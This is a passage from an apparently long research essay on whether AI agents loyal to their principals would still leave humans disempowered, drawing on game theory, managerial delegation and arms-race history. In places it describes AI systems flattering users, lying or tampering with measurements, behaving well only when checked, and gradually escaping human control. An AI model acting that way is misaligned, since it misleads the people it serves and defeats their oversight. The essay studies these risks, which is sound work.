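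Davidson tried to build the strongest case against his own view. Companies might find that customers prefer an AI that flatters them, stop offering a truthful one and eventually deceive even their own staff about it. The few people who still wanted the truth might own less than 1% of the world's wealth and lose every vote. He found this more convincing than he had expected. But he doubts that the market would reward falsehood so strongly that nobody could get a warning, and employees would have good reasons to keep a truthful model for themselves. The scenario also drops the assumption that the agents are faithful, because a faithful agent would not hide an approaching disaster to keep its user happy.

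Davidson's conclusion depends on humans keeping property and AIs not owning any. An early commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment*, who also expected power concentration, listed three conditions for that outcome. AIs must not lie egregiously or tamper with measurements, society must not grant them strong property rights before it is confident they are aligned, and there must be no world war that could destroy humanity or consume all its resources. A co-author of the paper replied that people could be seriously disempowered without any of these conditions failing completely, but that he expected the one about AI rights to fail first. The commenter was still unsure how this would leave all humans powerless, and asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone is starving while the economy builds gold statues of AI gods.

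Greenblatt acknowledges that none of this is reassuring for the typical person. His main remedy is to give everyone a loyal and competitive AI representative that advises them and acts on their behalf while they still have some power to protect. He would also require AI companies to let outside firms retrain their models, so that those firms could compete to offer the model most loyal to its user.

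Under his post, one critic asked what such a representative could do for a manual worker who had been replaced by robots and had nothing left to bargain with. Another worried that unequal computing power would leave a citizen with one modest model facing a government with tens of thousands of better ones, and that the citizen's model might come to hold whatever beliefs the government wanted. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025) adds that states and corporations pursue their own goals and concludes that personal representatives would help only at the margin. So the plan works only if people get their representatives early and those representatives are nearly as capable as the ones states and corporations use.

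### Walking into the trap with open eyes

Duvenaud thought Greenblatt had raised an obvious objection that the paper didn't directly address. He agreed that aligning AIs with their designers' intentions might be enough, because a loyal AI would look for ways to keep its principal out of collective-action traps. But he worried about how hard coordination would be, writing that "we might be fine" if it is easy, but "we might walk into a trap with eyes wide open" if it is hard.

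He compared humanity's future to that of monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who argue for them sincerely. But other people and organisations in the city care only about their own growth, and the representatives can't earn as much as people who have no monkeys to look after, so over time the representatives become a small and weak constituency. Companies and the government bid for the forest or tax it, and even monkeys with index funds eventually have to sell their land and then go broke paying rent.

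The monkeys' representatives are faithful, but the people who buy the forest serve no monkey. The analogy therefore fits Kosoy's worry about disloyal competitors better than a world in which every AI is loyal to someone. It could still describe a world where AIs serve institutions that no person really controls.

In the check-in game, an agreement to keep the checks raises each board's result from 2 to 3, a gain of 1. If negotiating and policing the agreement reduces each board's result by 0.5, a faithful manager recommends signing. If it reduces the result by 1.5, the same manager advises against signing and truthfully explains where the race will lead. Both boards then lose, although everyone has been loyal and well informed.

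But a board that expected to lose all control for good would pay far more than 1 to prevent it. Boards that foresaw this loss would fail to prevent it only if coordination were enormously expensive or the loss arrived in pieces that were each too small to be worth stopping. Suppose the race has twenty rounds, losing each round costs a board 1, and blocking each round takes a new agreement that costs 1.5. Blocking every round would cost 30, while losing them all would cost 20, so a faithful manager advises the board to accept each loss. A single agreement that covered all twenty rounds would be worth signing even at 15, ten times the price of an agreement for one round. Whether anyone could write such an agreement is uncertain, because competition, as Duvenaud put it, "operates on so many levels". Companies that reached an agreement with their domestic rivals would still have foreign rivals,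 and their governments would have rivals too.

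## What counts as a faithful agent

Greenblatt and *Gradual Disempowerment* often refer to different AI systems when they argue about faithful ones. A faithful AI might serve a person or an institution. It might do what its principal asks for today, or what the principal would want after some thought. People also disagree about how disloyal an agent can be and still count as faithful.

### Faithful to whom?

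Kulveit's doubts about personal AI representatives start from the idea that states, companies and, to some extent, ideologies pursue their own goals. He assigns 60% of today's agency to individual humans, 20% to companies and 20% to states, though he calls these numbers illustrative and nobody has measured them.

If everyone had a loyal AI but companies and states had none, people would gain at their expense. But Kulveit finds it strange to hope for an AI loyal to you personally in a world where no AI is loyal to the AI companies or the US government. If companies and states also have loyal AIs, the outcome depends largely on whose AI is better. A citizen who sues a large company today probably faces a stronger legal team, but has some chance of outsmarting it because humans still do the company's thinking. Kulveit expects a citizen with a cheap model to lose to a company that spends heavily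 on running the best one.

He thinks people would fall behind even if each of the company's AIs were no better than their own. A company now has to divide its thinking among many employees, who lose information as they pass it on and struggle to coordinate. AI would remove much of that handicap, because a company's AIs could share everything they know and follow one plan. The AIs of a million citizens would still be serving a million different people. The 60% could therefore shrink even if every citizen had a faithful agent. How fast it would shrink depends on how much a weaker negotiator loses to a stronger one, which researchers can test.

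Kulveit doubts that when companies gain, the humans who own and run them will gain too, because he thinks leaders mostly serve their institutions, for example by keeping the state powerful or the company growing. Leaders also pursue private interests, give way to pressure and try not to do anything egregiously bad to citizens or shareholders. In return they get status, money and a share of the power. Most of them don't notice the bargain, because they sincerely believe in what they are doing.

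He sees two possibilities for an AI that works for the US government. If it is loyal to the state in general, no human has real power over it, and officials end up rubber-stamping its decisions. If it is loyal to the president, the republic becomes a personal dictatorship, which he expects the state and the citizens to fight. But civil servants already obey elected superiors within limits that courts and legislators enforce, and an AI could work under similar rules. Several groups of humans would then share control.

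Greenblatt disputes the claim that an institution's goals leave people out. The stated purpose of a for-profit company is to benefit its shareholders, and it would fail at that if they ended up dead or powerless. He thinks democratic governments are similar. For him, "the question is who ultimately gets to spend the profits". If a few organisations did stop serving their owners' interests, the rest of the world could take them to court. Even if those organisations weren't stopped, humans would probably lose only part of their resources.

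However, as a participant in the 2021 discussion of the production web pointed out, companies mostly try to raise the value of their shares, which is not the same as benefiting the people who own the shares. The check-in game shows how much this can matter. An investor who owns half of each company gets 3 if both keep their human checks, 2.5 if one drops them and 2 if both do. A manager who serves that investor keeps the checks whatever the rival does, while a manager who serves only its own company drops them. Both managers are faithful, and the dilemma exists only for the one whose principal is the company. (Competition authorities would take an interest in the other one, since the same reasoning would tell it not to cut prices.)

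In a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a review of the paper by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Greenblatt tried to find out how much of the disagreement comes from this question. Duvenaud and his coauthors might expect that most people would never get a loyal AI, or that people would lose power even if everyone had one that represented their interests and controlled their assets. Greenblatt guessed that it was more the latter, and Duvenaud confirmed this but said he wasn't certain. So Duvenaud's version of the argument doesn't need AIs that serve institutions, while Kulveit's relies on them heavily.

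### Faithful to which wishes?

A smoker may want both a cigarette and a long life, and it isn't obvious which wish a faithful assistant should serve. Byrnes's "Law of Conservation of Wisdom" is a warning about assistants that serve the wish for the cigarette, because they add skill but no foresight.

Suppose a board cares only about the next two years, and its AI predicts that dropping human checks will benefit the company for five years and then cause the owners to lose control of it. A faithful AI warns the board, then helps it drop the checks anyway.

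This is too strong as a general law. People often act foolishly because they don't know what will happen, and an AI that makes good predictions can help with that without changing what they want. Greenblatt's shareholders and officials already want to be powerful in ten years, so an accurate forecast may be all they need. Byrnes's point matters more when the harm comes late, falls on other people or takes a form that nobody thinks to ask about. Some apparent failures of wisdom are also conflicts of values. Chávez, for example, may have understood what price controls would do and cared more about something else.

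Kulveit went further than Byrnes and called the idea of an AI that is both wise and loyal to one person "incoherent". He didn't explain why in that comment, but he may think that wisdom sometimes means opposing what the person wants. But human professionals routinely handle this conflict, as when a good lawyer tells clients what they don't want to hear and then follows their instructions.

One commenter on Mowshowitz's review was much more hopeful, arguing that gradual disempowerment would be solved by a "corrigible" AI, one that works as a part of its user and has no separate agenda. The commenter compared using such an AI to having prosthetic legs, whereas an independent AI agent is more like a sedan chair carried by other people. The comparison illustrates control well, since people with prosthetic legs choose where they go, but the legs don't help someone who is walking in the wrong direction.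 The commenter also admitted that the idea is still far from a technical plan.

An AI may also lack foresight because nobody trained it to have any. Companies might find it most profitable to build systems that are excellent at ordinary work but poor at noticing slow changes in society, which are hard to learn from training data. Such a system could still be faithful, since it would be doing its best.

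*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about how today's assistants handle conflicting wishes. It examines 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. (Duvenaud and one other co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* took part, and the rest of the team works at Anthropic.) The paper considers people disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

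A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the team mainly measured the potential for such harm. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion about a government plot. Severe cases in which users handed over their moral judgements or personal decisions were rarer still. But at 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

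The team also found signs of actual harm in 0.018% of conversations, where users appeared to have acted against their own values. Typically they had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These are small examples of what Byrnes has in mind, because the assistant supplied what the user asked for and the user later wished it hadn't.

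To see whether people like such conversations, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when users seemed to have acted or judged against their own values, and these users often showed signs of regret. But ratings were above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

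Developers train models on human ratings, which could in principle make assistants more flattering over time. One study tested this risk with 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Claude wrote up to 32 answers to each prompt, and the study selected the one that scored highest on a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will like. This selection did not change the share of disempowering answers much. That is mildly reassuring about this one training step, but the step didn't remove the problem either.

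The study gives some support to Byrnes, and a little to Davidson's scenario in which customers come to prefer an AI that flatters them. It can't give precise rates, because the classifiers make mistakes and the researchers saw each conversation in isolation. It also misses anyone who regretted a message but never told Claude. Nor can it show whether humans will lose control of economies or states, which the researchers describe as a more permanent and structural problem. They suggest a possible connection between the two problems, since teams of humans and AIs may outcompete humans who work alone. If the humans in those teams mostly pass on the AI's judgements, important work could drift away from human values. The researchers did not measure whether competition has this effect.

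### How faithful?

Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and thinks small faults matter because they accumulate. Some people hope that a nearly aligned AI will help correct its own remaining faults, but Critch doubts that this works from many starting points. He also doubts that anyone can define full alignment without considering how other people are bargaining with the AI's principal.

Christiano agrees that alignment comes in degrees and thinks it is too messy to capture in a single number. But he objects that the chief executive in Critch's story isn't close to aligned on any sensible scale. Someone might take your belongings and refuse to give them back when you ask, and you could prevent this only by checking on them every day. Or someone might behave well only when you can check, while understanding that their other actions will lead to your death. Christiano considers both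 to be central examples of what alignment research is trying to prevent.

Another participant suspected that the two disagreed about how much work a check-in takes. If a small team can do it in a couple of days, the chief executive was only slightly misaligned to begin with. If it takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, the board is constantly repairing something that was never very loyal. The participant guessed that Christiano expects check-ins to become much harder as AI grows more capable. Critch may expect them to stay fairly easy but think that companies will drop them anyway because even a short delay is too damaging.

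Christiano's examples suggest testing an agent's faithfulness by whether it gives back what it holds when its principal asks, and whether it mentions dangers the principal would want to know about. The manager in the check-in game passes because it writes the memo and would restore the checks if the board told it to. A chief executive fails if it keeps its board happy while drifting away from what the board wants. Critch's story therefore supports the claim about faithful AI only if a manager that passes this test would lead its company to the same outcome.

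A participant in the 2025 exchange with Greenblatt imagined an intent-aligned AI that offers to build a successor that will beat the competition but has only a 90% chance of being aligned. The AI is honest about the odds, and its principal agrees for fear of losing. If ten generations each accept the same gamble, the chance that the last one is still aligned is 0.9^10, or about 35%. At 99% per generation, it would be about 90%.

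The same participant pointed out that owners need evidence that an AI is loyal. Good evidence is likely to be expensive, and a company that skips it can move faster than one that gathers it, even if both companies' AIs are perfectly faithful.

Greenblatt thinks making AI loyal delays a company once, not repeatedly. He imagined two AI companies racing each other, with the careful one equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. It spends an extra month on safety, which gives it a 50% chance of a loyal AI. It still wins the race if it started more than a month ahead, which is true in a third of cases, so it wins with a loyal AI in one case out of six. If loyalty had required no delay, the figure would have been one in two. That is a large loss, but Greenblatt regards it as a failure to align AI and doesn't think "gradual disempowerment" describes it well.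 If every new generation of AI required another month, his careful company would soon have almost no chance.

### Owners who want a different kind of agent

All of this assumes that owners want a loyal agent if they can get one. Economists showed in the 1980s that competition can give owners a reason to prefer an agent whose goals differ from their own.

Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, describes a monopolist facing a possible newcomer. If the newcomer enters, the monopolist earns more by sharing the market than by fighting. The newcomer knows this, so it enters. But if the monopolist has already handed the business to a manager who would rather fight, the newcomer stays away, and the monopolist earns more than a manager devoted to profit could have earned for it. Vickers quotes Thomas Schelling, who observed that people use "thugs or sadists" to collect extortion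 for a similar reason. Their threats are believable because they will carry them out even when the person who hired them would not want to.

The same reasoning applies to competition between companies. As *Managerial delegation theory revisited* explains, Vickers, Fershtman and Judd (1987) and Sklivas (1987) showed that owners who care only about profit may do better by steering their managers towards a goal other than profit, such as sales. The managers then compete more aggressively and force rivals to produce less.

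Suppose two firms make the same product. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If the owners run the firms themselves, each chooses the output that earns the most given what the other produces. When the rival makes *q* units, the best choice is (90 − *q*)/2. Both owners are making their best choice when each produces 30 units. The price is then 40, so each owner earns 30 per unit, or 900 in total.

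Now owner A hires a manager whose pay depends on the firm's profit plus a bonus of 18 for every unit sold. (The manager receives only a tiny fraction of this total, so we can ignore the pay.) The bonus makes each unit seem 18 cheaper to produce, so the manager's best choice becomes (108 − *q*)/2. Owner B sees the contract, expects A's firm to produce more, and cuts back. A produces 42 units and B produces 24, with a price of 34. A earns 1,008 and B earns 576.

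If owner B hires the same kind of manager, both firms make 36 units, the price falls to 28 and each owner earns 648. The table shows the owners' profits, with A's first.

| | B has no sales bonus | B pays a sales bonus |
|---|---|---|
| **A has no sales bonus** | 900, 900 | 576, 1,008 |
| **A pays a sales bonus** | 1,008, 576 | 648, 648 |

The owners face the same dilemma as the boards in the check-in game. Also, at a bonus of 18, neither owner could gain by changing the amount alone.

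The manager with the bonus hides nothing and does what the owner intended when writing the contract, even though the choice of output, taken alone, looks like a failure of fidelity. When the rival makes 36 units, this manager also makes 36 and earns the owner 648, while a manager who cared only about the owner's profit would make 27 and earn 729. But the owner chose this manager on purpose. If the owner had openly hired one who cared only about profit, the rival's manager would have produced 42 units and the owner would have earned just 576. An agreement to do without bonuses would bring each owner back to 900, but the owners have no such agreement. The failure is therefore mainly one of coordination, and it leaves both firms with managers whose goals differ from their owners'.

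This counts against the view that disloyal AI is only a technical problem, because the owners in the example could have had perfectly loyal managers at no extra cost and decided against it. But the example is weak evidence that people would lose power. The owners lose 504 between them, while customers gain 792 because they buy more of the product at a lower price. The owners can also write new contracts next year.

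The result also depends on the type of competition. If the firms sold similar but not identical products and competed on price, each owner would want a less aggressive manager, because a high price encourages the rival to charge more too. Both owners would then earn more than if they ran the firms themselves. The fact that real managers chase sales doesn't prove that their owners planned it, because economists already had other explanations, such as managers having their own goals and owners being unable to fully supervise them.

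A sales bonus works only if the rival believes that the owner won't secretly cancel it. An owner who can tell the manager at the last minute to make 27 units will be tempted to do so, and a rival who expects this has less reason to cut back. Owners can therefore gain by giving up their power to intervene. For the same reason, a government might choose an AI that will carry out a threat even if the government changes its mind. That AI would fail Christiano's test because it wouldn't hand back control when its principal asked, even though this is what its principal had originally wanted.

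## What arms races show

People who argue that loyal agents can ruin those they serve often point to arms races. A minister who builds more warships because a rival country is building them is doing their job, and so is the rival's minister. The best-known case is the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914, partly because a world war followed it. Duvenaud uses that war to argue that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it.

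### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains how states can end up in an arms race even if none of them wants anything that belongs to the others. Much of what makes one state safer makes its neighbours less safe, a problem Jervis calls the security dilemma. States have few options as harmless as putting bars on windows, which alarms only burglars. Britain, for example, needed a navy big enough to protect its shipping, but a navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut them off from their colonies.

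He compares it to Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts. Each would rather have a share of the stag than a rabbit, but the stag escapes if anyone chases a rabbit. A hunter will stay if he trusts the others to stay, and otherwise will go for the rabbit. Trust would not help in the check-in game, where each side does better by dropping the checks whatever its rival does.

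The more a state stands to lose by disarming alone, the surer it must be that the other will disarm too. Suppose mutual disarmament is worth 4 to each of two states, being the only armed one is worth 3, a race is worth 2 and being the only unarmed one is worth 1. A state does better by disarming if it thinks the chance that the other will disarm is above 50%. If being the only unarmed state means conquest, and is worth −7 instead of 1, the chance has to be above 90%. Jervis thinks this fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else does. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions because it was an island, but Austria could not, because it had strong neighbours on all sides.

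Faithful agents should find this kind of race easier to prevent than the check-in game, because they only have to convince each other that their principals mean no harm. But Jervis points out that even leaders who want to preserve the status quo can't bind their successors. And some states want more than safety, as Germany did in the naval race.

### The naval race

Germany began to build a large battle fleet under its Navy Bills of 1898 and 1900. According to the historian Dirk Bönker's article *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015), Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz wanted two large warships for every three British ones. He reasoned that such a fleet would have a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, and that Britain would therefore have to accept Germany as an equal world power. For several years, the British worried more about France and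 Russia.

In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which had ten 12-inch guns when the usual number was four. Brose (2014) explains in *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy* that the ship made existing battleships obsolete and set other countries racing to catch up. Germany provided for three of the new large ships a year in 1906 and four a year in 1908. In 1909 many people in Britain suspected that Germany was secretly building even faster, and the British government raised taxes and ordered a large building programme.

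| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| **Naval spending, 1904** | £36.8m | £10.7m |
| **Naval spending, 1913** | £48.8m | £23.8m |
| **Army spending, 1913** | £28.3m | £78.3m |
| **New-type capital ships built or under construction, 1914** | 45 | 26 |

Germany more than doubled its naval budget and still fell short of Tirpitz's ratio, which would have required 30 ships. Britain could tax incomes and wealth, while the German government relied on taxes on consumption and had to borrow to pay for half of its new battleships. Germany also had a large army to pay for, and its shipbuilding budget fell by 15% after 1911. Bönker thinks Britain had won almost as soon as the race started, though German naval leaders struggled to admit it up to 1914. The spending figures are from Brose and the ship numbers are from Bönker.

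The two governments tried several times to negotiate a limit. In 1909 Germany offered to build warships more slowly if Britain first promised to stay neutral in any war on the continent. Britain wanted the slowdown first and refused to promise neutrality, since that would have allowed Germany to defeat France and Russia. The British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin in February 1912, but the talks failed over the same issue.

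Germany clearly lost by racing, because its spending bought neither the naval ratio nor the influence it wanted. Britain kept its lead but paid more for it than it would have under an agreement, which is why its government wanted one. The gains went to shipbuilders and their suppliers. The two governments lost mainly money. Public enthusiasm and the shipbuilding industry made it hard for them to back down, but both kept control of their fleets, and the German government was able to move money from the navy to the army when it felt threatened on land.

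### A disaster nobody wanted?

The war that followed caused nearly 40 million casualties. Historians disagree about how much the naval race contributed to it. Bönker thinks the race did not cause the decision to go to war, but that losing the race fed a panic among German leaders about their country's future, which made them willing to take extreme risks in July 1914. Brose gives the race a larger role, arguing that fear of German sea power helped bring Britain into the war. Britain also seized two battleships that its shipyards had just built for Turkey, and the resulting anger helped push Turkey to the German side.

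The race on land probably mattered more. In June 1914 Russia adopted a plan to enlarge its peacetime army by 45%, to almost 1.9 million men, by 1917. Helmuth von Moltke, the head of the German general staff, said that month that he wished things would "finally boil over", because Germany was ready and its position would only get worse. Germany's chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, admitted after the war that it had in a way been a preventive one. His generals had told him that Germany could still fight without being defeated in 1914, but not two years later. (A state that expects to grow weaker has a reason to fight now, which is one of the standard explanations of why states fail to reach bargains.)

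Whether the outbreak of the First World War was a collective-action failure depends on what the governments wanted. By the 1930s most historians blamed impersonal forces for the war. In 1961 the historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders had planned it and deliberately started it. *Guilt or Responsibility?* (Mombauer, 2015) reports that few of Fischer's colleagues fully accepted this, but that by the 1980s most agreed that Germany bore more responsibility than the other great powers.

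Christopher Clark challenged that agreement in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012). He found people in every capital who were willing to risk war, and called the crisis "the fruit of a shared political culture". He was harsher than most earlier historians on Serbia, Russia and France. His critics replied that he had left out much of the evidence of German scheming before the war. Mombauer shares this criticism and thinks a fuller account would have made Germany look worse.

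In *The New History of World War I* (2007), Lieber goes further than most of Clark's critics. He argues that German leaders provoked the war to dominate Europe, and that they knew it would almost certainly be long and bloody. In *Prudence vs Recklessness*, Schroeder (2025) says it has long been clear that Germany and Austria-Hungary started the July crisis. He thinks the real debate is about whose aims and decisions caused the war.

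If Lieber is right, the war is a poor example of a collective-action failure, because one government preferred it to the peace it could have had. Clark's account fits the pattern better, because in it several governments gambled, each hoping the others would back down, and the result was one that none of them had sought. Mombauer reports broad agreement that nobody in power intended a world war lasting several years. The evidence therefore supports a middle position, in which some leaders wanted a war but none wanted a long world war.

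She also reports that historians no longer think the war was inevitable, or that alliances and arms races caused it without anyone choosing it. One of them, Sean McMeekin, points out that the arms race was no less advanced during the Balkan crises of 1908–09 and 1912–13, which didn't lead to a general war. This weakens 1914 as an example of what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, one that reaches the same outcome whoever takes part. A few different decisions in Vienna or Berlin might have prevented the war that summer. Critch could reply that another crisis would have come in 1916, and nobody can rule that out.

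Duvenaud's suggestion that everyone could see the war coming is partly right. Early in 1914 Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, said that excessive spending on arms "must lead to a catastrophe" and that he saw "very little to be done". But the historian Holger Afflerbach thinks leaders had become overconfident after settling so many crises peacefully, which suggests that many of them did not expect the 1914 crisis to lead to war.

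Some evidence also supports Duvenaud's idea that efforts to prevent the war contributed to it. Grey avoided promising France and Russia his support because he did not want to encourage them. The historian Jörn Leonhard argues that this vagueness let Berlin hope that Britain would stay out, while Paris and St Petersburg hoped that it would join in. But Mombauer doubts that Grey could have achieved much, since neither Vienna nor Berlin wanted mediation.

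Several of the rulers who went to war in 1914 lost power for good. Wilhelm II had to abdicate, and the Bolsheviks came to power in Russia in 1917. But other people took over, so even this catastrophe moved power between groups of humans rather than taking it from all of them.

### Whom the generals served

Whether the generals and ministers of 1914 were faithful depends on who their principal was. Moltke was candid with the Kaiser about his fears and his advice. He warned that Russia would have a fully modern army from 1917 and pleaded with the Kaiser to face the facts. He may have been wrong about what war would bring, but a more honest general with the same beliefs would have said the same things, so honesty alone would not have kept Germany out of the war.

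Tirpitz is harder to judge. Successive chancellors and most of the civilians who worked on foreign policy wanted a naval agreement with Britain, and Tirpitz used his influence to block it. If he was the agent of the German government as a whole, he put his navy ahead of it. But the Kaiser loved the fleet, so Tirpitz may have been serving him faithfully.

An agent can also mislead a principal by omission. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about a possible British railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared what would happen if only Britain built a railway, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it recommended building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. Its author was probably trying to serve Britain well, but someone who read only the memorandum would not have known there was anything to negotiate.

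Ordinary citizens had the strongest reason to complain. *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* (Mulligan, 2016) describes how governments took care to present the war to their own people as defensive. German leaders could rally socialists and trade unionists because Russia had mobilised first. One German admiral wrote in his diary on 1 August that the government had succeeded very well in "making us appear as the attacked". If the public was the principal, its agents were unfaithful in several countries.

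The war is therefore a poor test of what faithful agents would do. An optimist about AI can argue that agents who told the public the truth and always mentioned the option of an agreement would have done better. Moltke's example suggests that they might still have failed, because a sincere forecast that your country will soon weaken is a reason to attack.

### How often arms races end in war

One case can't show whether arms races usually lead to war, so political scientists have tried to count how often they do. In 1979 Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. For each dispute he multiplied the rates at which the two sides had been arming, so the result was high only if both were arming quickly. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that came after an arms race (82%), but only 3 of the other 71 (4%).

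Critics soon found problems with his method. Two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, and a very large number can make up for a small one, so an index of this kind can pick up a build-up by only one side unless it is constructed carefully. A more important objection was that Wallace split the world wars into many separate pairs of countries. If three allies fight three others, there are nine pairs, so one war counts as nine pieces of evidence that arms races are dangerous.

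In 1983, Paul Diehl recoded the disputes with a different measure and found almost no relationship between mutual build-ups and war. War followed 3 of the 12 disputes that came after a mutual build-up (25%) and 10 of the 74 others (about 14%). With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the wars in his sample had no mutual build-up before them.

Susan Sample tried to settle the matter in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) by testing several measures of arms races on several lists of disputes. The link between arms races and war was positive and statistically significant in every combination, and removing the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference. In one comparison, which used Diehl's measure on a larger set of disputes, war followed in 14 of 53 cases with an arms race (26%) and 17 of 204 without one (8%).

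Sample's result is the most convincing of the three because it doesn't depend on a single way of counting. In that comparison, a dispute was about three times as likely to end in war if it followed an arms race. But states also arm because they already expect to fight, so the race may be as much a symptom of that expectation as a cause of war. Only 14 of the 53 disputes that followed an arms race ended in war. That count leaves out races that never produced a serious dispute, so the share of all arms races that end in war may be even lower.

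### Races that people stopped

Governments have sometimes agreed to stop racing. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy limited the total tonnage of their battleships. Britain and the United States had equal limits, Japan was allowed three-fifths as much as either, and France and Italy about a third each. The countries also scrapped ships and mostly stopped building new battleships for ten years.

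The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, the most expensive part of the naval race, for well over a decade. Haldane had failed to secure a naval agreement in Berlin in 1912, but the war had since made everyone poorer, and Germany no longer had a fleet to negotiate about. Battleships also take years to build and are almost impossible to hide, so each government could see whether the others were keeping their word. The treaty did not stop navies from competing in cruisers and other smaller ships, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

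The fall in nuclear weapons is larger and has lasted longer. The world had about 70,000 warheads at the 1986 peak and about 12,000 by 2025, a drop of more than 80%. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, made most of the cuts, and the United States and Russia still own nearly nine-tenths of the remaining warheads. Their last treaty limiting long-range weapons, New START, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

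Jervis's argument helps to explain why these cuts were possible. A country with thousands of warheads loses little if the other side secretly keeps a hundred too many, because it can still retaliate. Misplaced trust therefore does little harm, and neither government needs to be 90% sure that the other will comply. But the remaining warheads could still destroy much of the world, and the part of the arrangement that let each side check on the other has now lapsed.

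Both examples show that competitors can sometimes escape a race they all dislike. They also show that a loss can be reversible even after forty years, provided that what people have built does not resist being dismantled. A battleship has no preference about being scrapped and doesn't run the country that owns it. Anyone who expects an AI race to cause a permanent loss of control has to explain why AI would be different in this respect.

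### The race among AI companies

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. Their companies kept competing, and in November Anthropic and OpenAI released new flagship models.

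The executives may still have been sincere, since the boards in the check-in game also want a limit that neither would keep alone. But a public statement of support is easy to make, so it is weak evidence that a company would accept a real limit.

Amodei made more specific proposals in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and to let the government block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The criticism has some force, since companies that are already ahead can handle audits and delays more easily than new ones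 can, but a rule that benefits the leading companies can also be one the public needs.

The White House has so far relied on voluntary commitments that companies made in an accord signed with Trump on 29 September. According to Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Hiring auditors does not set a speed limit, though auditors could help check whether a company was keeping to one.

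A limit that binds only American companies may also fail. If they wait 60 to 90 days before each of five new generations of AI, they lose 10 to 15 months to a foreign rival that never waits. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks this worry is exaggerated. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published for 80,000 Hours, he argues that Chinese companies make much of their progress by building on American work, so a slowdown in the United States would slow China too. He thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

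His group's proposal, *Plan A*, is a deal in which the United States and China ban sudden leaps in AI capability and publish how they train their models. Each country would regulate its own companies, and everyone could verify what the others were doing. The group estimates that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. It expects monitoring equipment to add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre. If these estimates are right, data centres would be hard to hide, as battleships were.

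The proposal also faces a problem that the battleship treaty did not. Computing power keeps growing during a slowdown, so if the deal collapsed after some years, the race could restart with ten or even a hundred times as much. Kokotajlo's group wants the two countries, if the deal breaks down, to destroy the data centres they built under it. It is hard to imagine a government doing this just as it stops trusting its rival. The group puts the chance of anything like Plan A at only 5–20%.

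Kokotajlo thinks an AI race differs from a nuclear one because AI is much more dangerous to its owner. A country's warheads are very unlikely to explode by accident, but he thinks AI systems would probably turn on people under current conditions. That gives each side a selfish reason to slow down, whatever its rival does.

But this reason disappears if the AI is faithful. A government that fully trusted its AI would worry less about moving too fast and more about coming second. Solving technical alignment could therefore make the race harder to stop, because the competitors would be back in the position of Britain and Germany. Kokotajlo mentions that a president could still use obedient AI to end democracy at home. That danger might persuade citizens and legislators to support a deal, but not necessarily the president.

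A working agreement would have to cover every company and country that could plausibly take the lead, and make them give up something they wanted. Outsiders would need to be able to check compliance. The hardest test would come when one side believed it could win by breaking the rules, because the fear of exploitation that Jervis describes is strongest then. It would be good evidence of success if a leading developer had the chips and money for its next training run but did not start it, and its rivals could see this and also held back.

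## What shared resources and races to the bottom show

Overfished seas are the other standard precedent, along with arms races, for the claim about AI, and governments that undercut each other's taxes are a similar case. States in an arms race fear each other, but people who share a pasture or a fishing ground may be on excellent terms, and each still gains by taking a little more than is good for the group.

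### Herdsmen and villagers

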